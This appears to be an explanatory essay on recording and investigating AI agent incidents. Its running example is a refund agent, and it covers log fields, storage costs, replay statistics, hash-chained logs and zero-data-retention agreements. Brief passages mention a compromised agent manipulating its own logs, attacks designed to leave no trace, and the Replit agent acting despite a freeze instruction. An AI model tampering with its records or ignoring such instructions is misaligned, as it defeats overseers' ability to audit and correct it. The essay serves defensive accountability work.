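| Permissions | Agent's own account; read access to the whole store, catalogue version 88; refunds up to $100; no changes during the task | Shows what the agent could read and do |
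| Model | Exact version, settings and system prompt | Allows a replay |
| Retrieval | Search terms; eight items, each with its version, source and time; any failed searches | Reveals stale or missing data |
| Model input | Exact text of every call, in order, with any cuts marked | Shows what the model received |
| Action | Payment request as sent, with the payment system's reply | Shows what the agent did |
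| Explanation | "Refund is within policy", marked as unverified | Gives a claim to test |
| Approval | None required | Shows whether a person could have stopped the payment |
| Integrity | Numbered entries, with a check value held by an outside auditor | Helps to detect alterations |

The original log of five items left out the manager's email and two of the policies. With this record, the investigator could immediately read the email's exact words about waiving the limit. She could check whether the page with the 30-day limit was among the five policies that arrived. If the order record came from the overnight copy, the retrieval entry would give the time of the copy, and she could compare that time with the live database, which showed a refund at nine that morning.

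A record can include a definition of the agent's intended data only if somebody has written one. The entry has to identify the specification in force on the day the agent acted, because a retailer that rewrites its rules after a complaint could make the email look permitted or forbidden in hindsight. "Published policies" is also more precise than "policy documents", whose meaning the retailer and its vendor could dispute.

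Different components should write different fields of the record. The software that fetches a document is best placed to log the fetch, as was the case with Copilot's missing entries, and the payment system can confirm a payment. The agent should supply only its explanation.

The record also contains another customer's order, so the retailer would have to justify keeping it under the GDPR.

### What the record would cost to store

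Storing the exact input of every call may seem to take a lot of space, because an agent's input grows as it works. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls to its model. The first input has 50,000 tokens, each later one is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, and a token takes 4 bytes.

The model receives 3,560,000 tokens over the 40 calls (40 × 50,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39)). Storing every input in full takes about 14.2 MB at 4 bytes per token.

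Most of that is repetition, because each input contains everything in the one before it. The last input, with 128,000 tokens, contains all the text from the other 39. Storing each piece of text once takes about 0.5 MB, roughly 28 times less. The saving increases with the length of the task. With 80 calls, storing every input in full would take 41.3 MB, and storing each piece once would take 0.8 MB.

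The software also has to store, for each call, an ordered list of the pieces in the input. If the first call has ten pieces, each later call adds two, and each reference takes 32 bytes, the 40 lists add about 0.06 MB. The lists are essential when compaction removes part of the history, because they show which pieces were still in the input at each step. In the Replit case, such a list could have shown whether the instruction to freeze was in the input when the agent issued the command.

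A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day and keeps the records for 180 days would hold about 26 terabytes if it stored every input whole, or about one terabyte if it stored each piece once. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost around $510 or $20 a month, respectively. Backups, indexing and security would add to the bill, but a company that can afford 2.8 million model calls a week has little reason to call storage too expensive.

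Records of agents that work from pictures of the screen need more storage. Forty images of 500 KB each take up 20 MB, and storing repeated data only once saves little because the images differ.

Vispute and Kadam estimate that their format would need 25 to 130 KB for a ten-step investigation, compared with about 560 KB for a common method that saves the agent's whole state at every step. They base this estimate on a simplified example, not measurements. Their format also makes keeping the raw data optional, so a record can be small because it leaves out what an investigator needs.

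### What replay can and cannot establish

Even with a complete record, the investigator would need replays to find out whether the manager's email caused the refund. Vispute and Kadam distinguish two kinds of replay. In a "mock" replay, the agent receives the recorded tool results, while in a "live" replay it queries the real systems again.

A live replay of the kettle case would be misleading. The retailer has now paid the customer, so the agent would find a completed refund on her order and might refuse a second one. A mock replay avoids this because it uses the old results. It is also safer, since the agent can't make another payment.

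But a mock replay works only while the agent makes the same requests it made the first time. Without the email, the agent might search for a policy on late returns that it didn't look up the first time, and the record would contain no result for that search. The investigator would need a copy of the data store as it was on the day of the original run. If she made up a plausible result instead, the replay would partly test her guess.

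Because the model's output varies, the investigator also needs enough replays to distinguish the email's effect from chance. Suppose she runs 20 with the email and 20 without, and the agent pays in three of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it. This is only weak evidence that the email caused the payments. If the email made no difference and three of the 40 runs ended in a payment, all three would be runs with the email about 12% of the time (20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38). With 100 replays of each kind and 15 payments, if the email made no difference, the chance that all 15 would be in runs with the email is less than one in 50,000.

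More replays do not help if the model has changed. A company that uses a hosted model depends on the supplier to keep the old version available, and suppliers regularly retire models. Vispute and Kadam suggest replaying 50 past investigations with a newer model to see whether an update would change the conclusions. This would show how the new version behaves but could not establish why the old one acted as it did.

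### Altered records, missing entries and changed sources

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the record. A common safeguard is a hash, a short check value that software calculates from data. Changing even one letter produces a different hash. If each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it, altering or removing an entry in the middle causes a mismatch with the next entry's hash.

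Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every hash, or delete the last few entries. An outside auditor who regularly receives the latest hash can detect both, at least for entries made before the last hash was sent.

But hashes cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote. If the scaffolding never logged the manager's email, or an attacker disabled logging before the first entry, the hashes would not show that anything was missing. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its logs, and that an attacker who knows how the reporting works may design an attack that leaves no trace in it. They treat completeness as an unsolved problem.

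An independent count, such as the one in the store's access log, can expose some omissions. Companies that sell access to models usually report how many tokens each call used, because they charge by the token. If the supplier counted 52,700 tokens and the recorded input adds up to only 52,000, 700 tokens are missing, about the length of a one-page email. The investigator can't tell from the count what text is missing, but she knows she can't treat the record as complete. This check works only if she counts tokens exactly as the supplier does and the supplier adds no text of its own.

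Web pages and shared files can change within minutes of an agent reading them. An investigator could use a hash of the page to confirm that a copy found elsewhere was identical to what the agent received, but could not recover the page from the hash. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend recording the version number of outside data where one exists, and storing a full copy if there is none or if the agent itself can change the data.

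The refund agent's record would need only the version numbers of the published policies, as long as the retailer keeps the old versions. It should include the full email, because a mailbox owner can delete the original.

### When the record also watches employees

Records of an agent's work often describe the people working alongside it. If a clerk has to approve large refunds, the record will show when she received each request and how quickly she approved it. That helps an investigator, because an approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the request. But a manager could use the same times to rank the clerks.

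*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of this group thought the changes were for the better. Some described colleagues who had become more careful with customers' details.

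In the survey, 22% said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade it, and 16% said their organisation had to record things it would prefer not to. One respondent described people who altered large amounts of information before an audit to meet their performance targets, then changed it back.

Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through an online platform, and most had five years' experience or less. The questions covered algorithmic systems in general, so the percentages may not apply to agents. Respondents also described their colleagues' conduct, which they may have misread. But the survey is good evidence that record-keeping can change the behaviour it is meant to document.

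In the audit story, an agent that read the database during the audit would have received the altered figures, but by the following week the database would have shown the originals again. An investigator who looked only at the current contents might conclude that the agent had invented its numbers. A record of the text the agent received, or a database that keeps every version, would show what had happened.

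Employees have less reason to evade a record if their managers can't use it against them for unrelated purposes. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's rules on aviation incidents, which require people to report incidents, remove names from the reports, and protect those who report from punishment. A retailer could similarly let investigators see how long a clerk took over a disputed refund but keep such times out of performance reviews. This restriction would be harder to enforce inside a company than in a national reporting system, because the manager and the investigator may be the same person.

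### When the model's supplier keeps nothing

Some companies avoid the privacy problem by arranging for their supplier not to keep their data. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention" agreements to approved customers. The supplier then doesn't store the customer's inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. This appeals to businesses that handle medical or legal documents, because there is usually no stored copy to steal or subpoena.

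It also means that the supplier may have nothing to give an investigator. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They propose limiting these agreements to customers who meet strict conditions, which could reduce some kinds of incidents, such as deliberate misuse. That seems sensible, but an agent at a well-run, well-intentioned hospital can still read the wrong file, and screening customers does little to prevent that or help explain it afterwards.

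The customer can keep the record instead, because its own scaffolding usually assembles the model's input and can save a copy before sending it. The agreement with the supplier doesn't prevent this, and the sensitive text stays with the organisation that already holds it. For the refund agent, the retailer could fill in nearly every field of the table this way.

It could not record text that the supplier adds to the input on its own servers, or any of the model's reasoning that the supplier doesn't return. There would also be no second copy outside the retailer's control. In the Key Largo case, a second copy that Tesla did not hold revealed the truth. If the retailer is under investigation, outsiders would have to trust the record it chose to keep.

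A supplier could provide a partial check without storing any of the text. For each call, it could keep the time, the number of tokens, and hashes of the input and output. If the retailer later produced its record, an investigator could recalculate the hashes and see whether they matched. A call missing from the record would show up as a hash with no matching text. Short or predictable messages need extra protection, because someone could guess the text and test each guess against the hash. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this if only the customer keeps the value.

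Customers might object that even hashes and times are data, and that they had paid for no data to be kept. The agreement would have to list hashes and times as an exception. The check would also fail if the retailer had deleted its own copy, because the supplier's hashes alone could prove only that the agent had received something.
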